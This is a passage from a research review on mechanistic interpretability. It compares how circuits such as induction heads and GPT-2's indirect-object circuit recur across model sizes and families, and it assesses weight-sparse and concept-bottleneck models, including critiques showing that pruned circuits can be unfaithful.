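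They then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer instead of copying one. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered.

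So models can learn these tasks without induction heads appearing suddenly. A weaker form of the stepping-stone idea could still be true, because the altered training left some prefix matching in place. Both models also had low accuracy. The main comparison used one training run of each, though runs with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word instead of one token at a time. Some of them started out as ordinary induction heads in OLMo-2, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. These findings partly support Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis, which included heads that match similar items as well as identical ones. However, the paper found little overlap between the heads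 that copy tokens and those that copy concepts.

Without its token-copying heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was given to repeat. It could still translate words as well as before. Removing the concept heads instead damaged translation but left exact copying intact.

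## Language-model circuits followed across training and size

Besides induction heads, which are a single component, researchers have followed a whole circuit across models. The circuit picks out the right name in a sentence and uses induction heads as one of its parts. These comparisons are the best direct evidence that mechanisms in small language models recur in larger ones.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

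A model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which has about 117 million weights and 144 attention heads, does this. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left over. According to Wang and colleagues, the model does much the same:

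1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and pass it on, mainly as a position to avoid.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names. The signal from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

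The induction heads here mark a position instead of predicting the next token, so finding an induction head in a model doesn't show what the head is used for.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To find it, the researchers replaced one head's output with the output it produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach only chosen later components and measured the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, 87% of the normal gap remained.

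The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. Inserting a sentence about Mary having a good day raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John left it at 0.4%. (The team concedes that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.)

But the circuit is incomplete. Removing all the name-mover heads shrank the gap by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found mismatches as large as 87% of the original gap.

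### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. Besides the indirect-object task, they used three others:

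- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

For each snapshot, an automated method estimated how much each connection mattered. The circuit was the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The heads in these circuits changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Performance held up because other heads took its place.

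Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed, by measuring how much of the effect at each of the indirect-object circuit's three steps came from heads of the expected type. These shares stayed steady through training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. So the small model's mechanism recurs in the larger ones and accounts for much of the effect there. In few-shot learning, by contrast, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads.

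At a share of 50%, heads the researchers could not classify still account for half the effect at that step. The researchers also tested the algorithm's stability only on the indirect-object task. For the other three tasks, they tracked performance and the circuits' size and membership.

Some details differ between models too. The circuit in the 160-million-weight Pythia model has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in larger Pythia models have them. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right answer, but in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of the repeated name.

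Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues think that more heads share each role in a large model, not necessarily that the heads become more specialised. A description of the algorithm can therefore apply to a model of a different size even if the list of heads does not.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

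Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, sets out five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Functional:** the components do the same job, so removing them has similar effects.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in similar layers, counted either from the bottom or as a fraction of the model's depth.
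- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The others are additional evidence, and they can come apart.

He tested two of them, timing and position, on previous-token heads. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine copies of each that started from different random weights. A head's score on a text of *n* tokens is

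(1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token *i* to the token before it. A head that always attends one token back scores 1.

Such heads emerged after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

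The heads' positions were less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others, and positions agreed little across sizes. Trott did not remove any heads, so his results don't establish functional correspondence, the only kind of correspondence he considers essential.

### Differences between model families

The Pythia models share a design and training data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026; ICLR) compared them with GPT-2 models on the indirect-object task.

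Their method doesn't require an explanation of either model. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a variant's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other model. Each of *n* rounds has two such comparisons, and *s* counts how often the variant is closer to its original. The score, which they call congruity, is

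1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If every variant is closer to its original, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If only half are, the test cannot distinguish the two models and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list scored about 0.01 when compared with networks that counted duplicates. Networks that sorted by different methods averaged 0.43 when compared with each other.

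On the indirect-object task, average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, but only 0.13 between them. Under this method, the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia counted as equivalent to the 160-million-weight one. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues, and with earlier work in which Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Models in a family may also have similar vectors because they share a design and data, so the grouping is not independent proof of a shared algorithm.

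*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports sharper differences between three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Unlike the other two, OLMoE sends each token through only some of its MLP parts. Xu removed heads that attended in the ways Wang and colleagues had described, and measured the change in accuracy on the indirect-object task.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
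|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover heads removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The most important type of head is different in each model, though compensation by other heads may hide the roles of some heads. Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together cut Pythia's accuracy by 53 points. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. This unexplained discrepancy is a reason to treat the table with caution.

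### Attention design and the size of circuits

Model families differ in how their attention heads are built. A head uses queries and keys to determine where to attend, and values to determine what to copy. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. To save memory, Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values.

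*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three models from each family on the indirect-object task, induction, and recall of facts such as capital cities. It measured how many attention heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, before a model lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
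| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The factual-recall column uses facts that every model in the family knew. The paper's text gives eight heads, not one, for the smallest Qwen model.)

A model's attention design predicts these counts better than its number of weights does. The largest Qwen model breaks after fewer removals than the smallest Pythia model on all three tasks. If this holds generally, some large models may be easier to study directly than small ones of a different design, which would reduce the need to study small models in their place.

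However, the counts are not fully comparable. In these Qwen models, six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one shared set disrupts all six or seven. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. That head may do general processing that every task needs, in which case removing it would break the task without revealing much about how the model solves it. Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers as a control, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. The model families also differ in training data and recipe, and he acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would take matched models.

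Venkatesh's Pythia counts for the indirect-object task don't rise with model size, although Tigges and colleagues found that circuits grow. Venkatesh counted the components whose loss destroys performance, while Tigges and colleagues counted those needed to preserve most of it. Both findings can hold because a large circuit can still depend on two or three heads.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

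In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested transfer by using a small model's circuits to predict a larger model's. They gave every head and MLP block in the small model an importance score for a task, then multiplied the list of scores by a learned matrix to predict the larger model's scores. To judge a prediction, they kept only the larger model's components with the highest predicted scores working normally and measured how much of its behaviour survived, averaging over different cutoffs.

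The best results came from predicting a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model from a 1-billion-weight one. With a matrix learned on five tasks and tested on a sixth, the predictions averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and an average of 0.38 for importance scores estimated directly in the larger model. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size, and much weaker in Qwen2.5.

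Scrambling the small model's scores lowered prediction quality from 0.48 to 0.27 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.31 to 0.28 on the indirect-object task. The small model's circuit therefore added little on the indirect-object task, even though that task has the strongest evidence for a shared algorithm. Learning the matrix also requires many runs of the larger model, so researchers can't use this method to study a model they cannot access.

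### Tasks the small models can already do

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could manage, and by the end of training every model except the weakest performed about equally well on each task. The 2.8-billion-weight model therefore had almost no advantage over the 160-million-weight one, and we can't infer from their shared algorithm how the larger model does tasks that the smaller one can't. The researchers say that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends.

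In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, on four-option exam questions, a task that the small models in its family could not do. They scored the models on either the letter of the answer or its text.

| Model size | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
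| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. Even when a question simply asked which option matched a given word, only the largest model beat chance, so the smaller two had no working circuit for this to find.

The methods developed on small models still worked on Chinchilla. The team measured how much each component contributed directly to the logits and found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the total direct contribution to the correct letter's logit. Of these, 32 were attention heads, out of the model's 5,120. Copying the activations of those 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

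The most interesting of these are the correct-letter heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. Earlier heads appear to first carry information from that option's text to the end of the prompt.

The heads that write the answer attend to the answer letters themselves. Lieberum and colleagues say that one might have expected the model to store each letter with its answer text, then attend to the text and read off the letter, as an analogy with induction heads would suggest. This plausible guess based on a small-model mechanism would have been wrong, which the researchers found out by examining the large model.

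They were less successful in explaining what information the heads use. Three dimensions were enough to reproduce where the correct-letter heads attend, and these seemed to encode "Nth item in a list". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. With digits as labels, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Later work by Dai and colleagues, summarised in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), also suggests that models find an answer's place in the list and then look up its letter.

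Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently hard to learn. Shao and colleagues successfully used a 1-billion-weight Llama model to predict a larger model's multiple-choice circuit, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a small model with different training data might have stood in for Chinchilla on this task, and Lieberum and colleagues' study is a weaker test of abilities that do require a large model.

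## Weight-sparse transformers, which give up capability to be readable

Researchers usually describe the circuits of ordinary language models in terms of whole attention heads, because single neurons and weights each take part in too many computations to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make these smallest parts readable from the start by training models with almost all weights forced to zero, and measured how much capability the models lost. They found a large trade-off between accuracy and readability, whereas for tabular data this trade-off often disappears when someone measures it.

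### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers, most with eight layers, trained on Python code that larger models wrote. Training is standard except for a step after each update that keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. This step keeps every weight at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A dense model is an ordinary one, in which nearly every weight is nonzero.

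A neuron in a dense model can read from and write to every channel, meaning every number in the vector that one layer passes to the next. In a sparse model, it connects to only a few channels. Spreading one concept over many neurons would leave fewer connections for other computations, so training tends to give each concept a few neurons of its own.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two. In a third, the correct token depends on whether a variable was assigned a set or a string earlier, because Python adds to them in different ways.

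For each task, an algorithm then looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. It learns an on/off switch for every node (a neuron, or a single channel that some component reads or writes) by minimising

loss on the task + λ × number of nodes kept

which has the same form as the objective CORELS uses to find short rule lists. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text. The target loss is 0.15, which is what a model would get by always giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Whatever remains is the circuit, and its size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The team's measure of interpretability is the average circuit size over the 20 tasks, and its measure of capability is loss on ordinary Python text.

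A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand. They picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

The clearest of the three works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
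2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring everything in between, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. If the copied value is positive, it favours a double mark. If it is negative, it favours a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. By comparison, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, each with nearly 200,000 weights.

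The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers think someone could have found the circuit by tracing weights, without knowing the task in advance.

That would be much harder for the bracket circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers didn't describe have another 1,217. The researchers only partly explain how the model remembers a variable's type.

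### What readability costs

Compared with dense models that had about the same loss on Python text, the sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller. There are several ways to trade capability for readability or to gain both:

| Change | Loss on Python text | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| More training text | better | usually larger |
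| Larger model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |

The last row is encouraging because a wider model with the same number of connections can be both more capable and easier to read. The extra width allows more ways to arrange those connections. The researchers call this an improvement in the capability-interpretability frontier, the best readability available at each level of capability.

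Computing power is the obstacle to building a sparse model that is readable and as capable as any dense one. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more of it than dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of them. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while everything else on the chip manages about 60 trillion. The researchers argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would perform worse than one designed for dense models, because it would need extra space for wiring.

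They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. GPT-3 is thousands of times larger. The team therefore doesn't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, so its findings are useful for frontier models only if they transfer.

### Do the circuits transfer to dense models?

Gao and colleagues think sparse and dense transformers of all sizes may learn the same circuit motifs, or recurring patterns of computation. They offer three pieces of evidence.

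The first is that the same tokens are easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict. Token difficulty correlates between them about as strongly as between two dense models that started from different random weights. But this compares only the models' outputs, not how they compute them.

The second comes from the bracket circuit. To find out how deeply nested a list is, the model marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with too few brackets. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar capability.

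This is a good result, since an explanation of one model led to a correct prediction about another. It fits the idea that the dense models average too, but doesn't prove it. Long lists could also cause errors in a model that counts brackets in some other way, and the researchers did not trace the dense models' circuits to check.

The third piece of evidence uses what the team calls bridges. Here the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between them at every layer. If *d* is the dense model's vector at some layer and *s* is the sparse model's, the bridge learns an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* such that

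*f*(*d*) ≈ *s* and *g*(*s*) ≈ *d*

Training also includes mixed runs, in which the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the bridge translates the output, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers, or the other way round. Each mixed run has to give the same predictions as the dense model alone.

A bridge lets researchers translate an edit to one readable channel in the sparse model into an edit to the dense model. The researchers gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "type of quote" channel to the value it has for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The same kind of edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

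The edits show that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a form that affects its output, and that the bridge can be used to find it. They are weaker evidence that a sparse model trained by itself would learn the same mechanism, because the bridged model was trained to match its dense partner.

All three pieces of evidence also concern dense models about as weak as the sparse ones. For a finding from a sparse model to apply to a frontier model, it must transfer from sparse to dense models and from weak to strong ones, and these experiments test only the first step. Small models can already do the 20 tasks, which was also a limitation of the indirect-object comparisons.

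For the second step, the team plans to build a series of sparse models up to about the capability of GPT-3. Researchers could catalogue the motifs they find and use the catalogue to decide what to look for in frontier models. Another idea is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The catalogue plan doesn't require every motif to transfer, because a motif would only be a hypothesis about the frontier model. Someone would still have to test it there, as Lieberum and colleagues did when they found that the obvious guess about Chinchilla was wrong.

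Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect explanations of complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated help to understand them. On pessimistic assumptions, they think capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". In its announcement, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. If the pessimistic view is right, the circuits are simple because the tasks are simple, and making the models bigger won't help explain how they do harder ones.

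### Drori's replication

These arguments assume that the circuits describe what the sparse models do. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori reported evidence that they may not. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories. The sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. He applied nearly the same pruning method to three tasks: continuing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", a simpler version of the indirect-object task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

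The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they were unfaithful.

Pruning can find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed only about 10 nodes, but a faithful method should have found no circuit for the nonsense task. Drori tested for this problem because earlier studies had used similar methods to extract working circuits from networks with random weights.

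The second sign is that pruning can erase attention patterns. In the original model, one head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over every token. This still worked because pruning had kept only the channels that respond to names, so nothing else got through. The circuit therefore leaves out how the model finds the name, an important part of what it does.

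Third, a node can have a different function in a pruned circuit than in the original model. In one pruned circuit, a node detected questions, but in the original model, its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

The fourth sign is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs that the original model usually gets right. In the simplified indirect-object task, a typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the answer is "him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite genders. Two rules work on all of these: match the pronoun to the first name's gender, or to the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning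 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

Anyone who read one of those circuits would have come away with a clear, simple and wrong account of the model.

Part of the explanation may be that a transformer scales its final vector to a standard size before producing its output. Pruning removes most of what contributes to that vector, so what remains gets scaled up and can have a much larger effect than it had in the original model. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They behaved better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

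#### What the criticism applies to

Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A model could be readable even if this method of reading it is unreliable. But the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller depends on the pruning method, and he suggests repeating the comparison with a better one.

His pruning also differed from the original, which may matter. He set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he says, averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. The same commenter thought the changes in what nodes and attention heads do demonstrated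 the problem very clearly.

Another commenter reported seeing similar things with a different method, and suggested that they happen because an algorithm free to choose which nodes to remove from a large network can find a set whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The commenter proposed using two opposing algorithms, one that picks the nodes to keep and another that tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the other nodes to disable. A circuit that survives this doesn't depend on a lucky combination of removals.

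A third commenter asked whether the results were just a case of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small parts that can learn a task well. The commenter argued that you will eventually find a usable screw if you search through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal, but this doesn't mean that a real screw's shape tells you nothing about its purpose. The commenter accepted someone's correction that the hypothesis is about parts that are later trained, whereas the earlier studies Drori cited found parts that worked without training.

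Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It requires, among other things, that the result stay the same when a node outside the circuit is given the value it would have on any other text. A test that only holds the node at its average is easier to pass.

Their bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted how the whole, unpruned model would fail on long lists. Pruning alone can't produce a correct prediction like that. The team also checked the other two hand-studied circuits by changing individual nodes. For the remaining 17 tasks, there is much less reason to think that the unpruned model uses the small circuits.

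### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is not to prune. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a function that can be described in one line. They removed one weight from a model, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model suggest short rules describing what those places had in common, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

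To score a rule, they restored the weight only at the places the rule picks out. If *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*₀ its loss without the weight, and *L*ᵣ its loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, then the score is

1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it after *import* and *from* lowers the loss to 2.0001. The rule then accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A good rule must account for at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the rule applies must recover no more than 25% of the effect. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text.

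The researchers tested each rule on text that had played no part in choosing it. This is how many of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that passed:

| Model | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

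The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both learned from the same stories. It supports the claim that sparse training itself makes a model more readable, despite the pruning's flaws. The method also revealed structure not visible at the level of neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

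Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still have no reliable rule, though. Some may do something that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. Weights with a large effect on the loss were more likely to have one, at about one in four. Even a complete list of rules would not explain how the model works, because a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

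### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity means most weights are zero. This is a simple way to guarantee sparse circuits, but Gao says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

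In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), who had also worked on the tests of partly random SAEs, kept the weights as dense as usual and made the activity sparse, which takes less compute than making the weights sparse. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any token.

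They measured readability with the kind of test used for SAE features, based on a language model's descriptions of what activates each neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866, and a dense model with the same loss averaged 0.605. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 0.667, so the gain came mostly from the limit on activity, not the extra width.

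At this scale, a readable model with the same loss is possible, but its MLP blocks have to be eight times as wide. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to

*M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width of the MLP blocks and *K* is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times the width to make up for. The researchers see this as a route to larger readable models, but it is an extrapolation from tiny ones, and they say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond what a model this size can represent.

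The readability score also needs some caution, because Heap and colleagues got high scores on a similar measure from transformers with random weights. Circuits provide some separate evidence. For 14 of 15 further story openings, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the probability the model gave to the right next word, and the typical number was 12.

The model's main purpose is to test interpretability tools. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which features an SAE should find, but this model's neurons provide a good set of reference features. The researchers used them to compare an SAE trained on an MLP block's output with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the block's input. The transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the reference features, and the SAE's had 0.47. Someone might now prefer transcoders for studying a strong model,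 on the assumption that the method's success will transfer. That seems to assume less than expecting the strong model to contain the same circuits, although a tool that works on eight active neurons in a story-writing model may not work as well on a much messier one.

The team also studied how neurons become hard to read by training a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse blocks. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One combined neurons for parts of the body, for verbs after "they", and for expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing. But the dense block was trained to copy a sparse one, so it was bound to contain the sparse features in some form. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ordinary dense models are also compressed versions of sparse ones, which would help the case for transfer if true.

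### Readable models with billions of weights

Two groups have built much larger language models that are meant to be interpretable by design, using looser constraints than weight sparsity.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. Before each MLP block, the model has to rewrite its vector as a combination of a few features from a large fixed dictionary. This is like putting an SAE inside the model, so that later layers receive only the features, not the original vector. Storing a huge dictionary for every layer would be slow, so the model computes each feature's direction from a formula as needed.

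The larger model had slightly lower loss than a dense model of the same size (2.81 against 2.83) and did a little better on two standard tests. However, it needed 20 billion tokens of training text, compared with 3 billion for the dense model. Mack and colleagues estimate that their design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar capability. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times for weight sparsity, but the attention heads and weights remain as hard to read as before.

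The largest model is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion weights and fills in missing tokens a block at a time instead of predicting one token after another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. An ordinary transformer processes the text, and then another layer splits the transformer's final vector into a sum of named concepts from a list of more than 33,000, a sum of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. The score for each possible token is exactly the sum of these three parts' contributions, so a reader can see which concepts raised it.

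The report compares the model with open models of a similar size:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

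Steerling-8B beats the two weakest comparison models and is about 16 points behind the strongest. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so some of the gap is not due to interpretability. Nobody has trained an 8-billion-weight version without the concept layer on the same data, which would separate the effect of the concept layer from that of computing power.

Madsen and colleagues did run that comparison on smaller models, and conclude that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million, a disadvantage that naturally shrinks with scale. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, says that language models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

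It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B is readable. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model*, objects that only the final vector goes through the concept layer. Its author worries that the model could look interpretable even if the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions.

The concepts affect the output. When the researchers strengthened a concept inside the model, its presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.91 when they asked for it in the prompt. This made the writing worse, though further training improved the scores for both concept presence and writing quality. However, only the concept layer is readable. The transformer underneath determines which concepts to activate, and it is as opaque as any other. If the model solves an arithmetic problem, the concept layer may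 show that an arithmetic concept contributed to the answer, but not how the model calculated it.

The concept layer accounts for about 88% of the contributions to the model's scores, but this headline measure of interpretability includes the unnamed concepts. The researchers could have raised it to 100% by removing the remainder. They kept the remainder because removing it from a smaller model had reduced capability too much.

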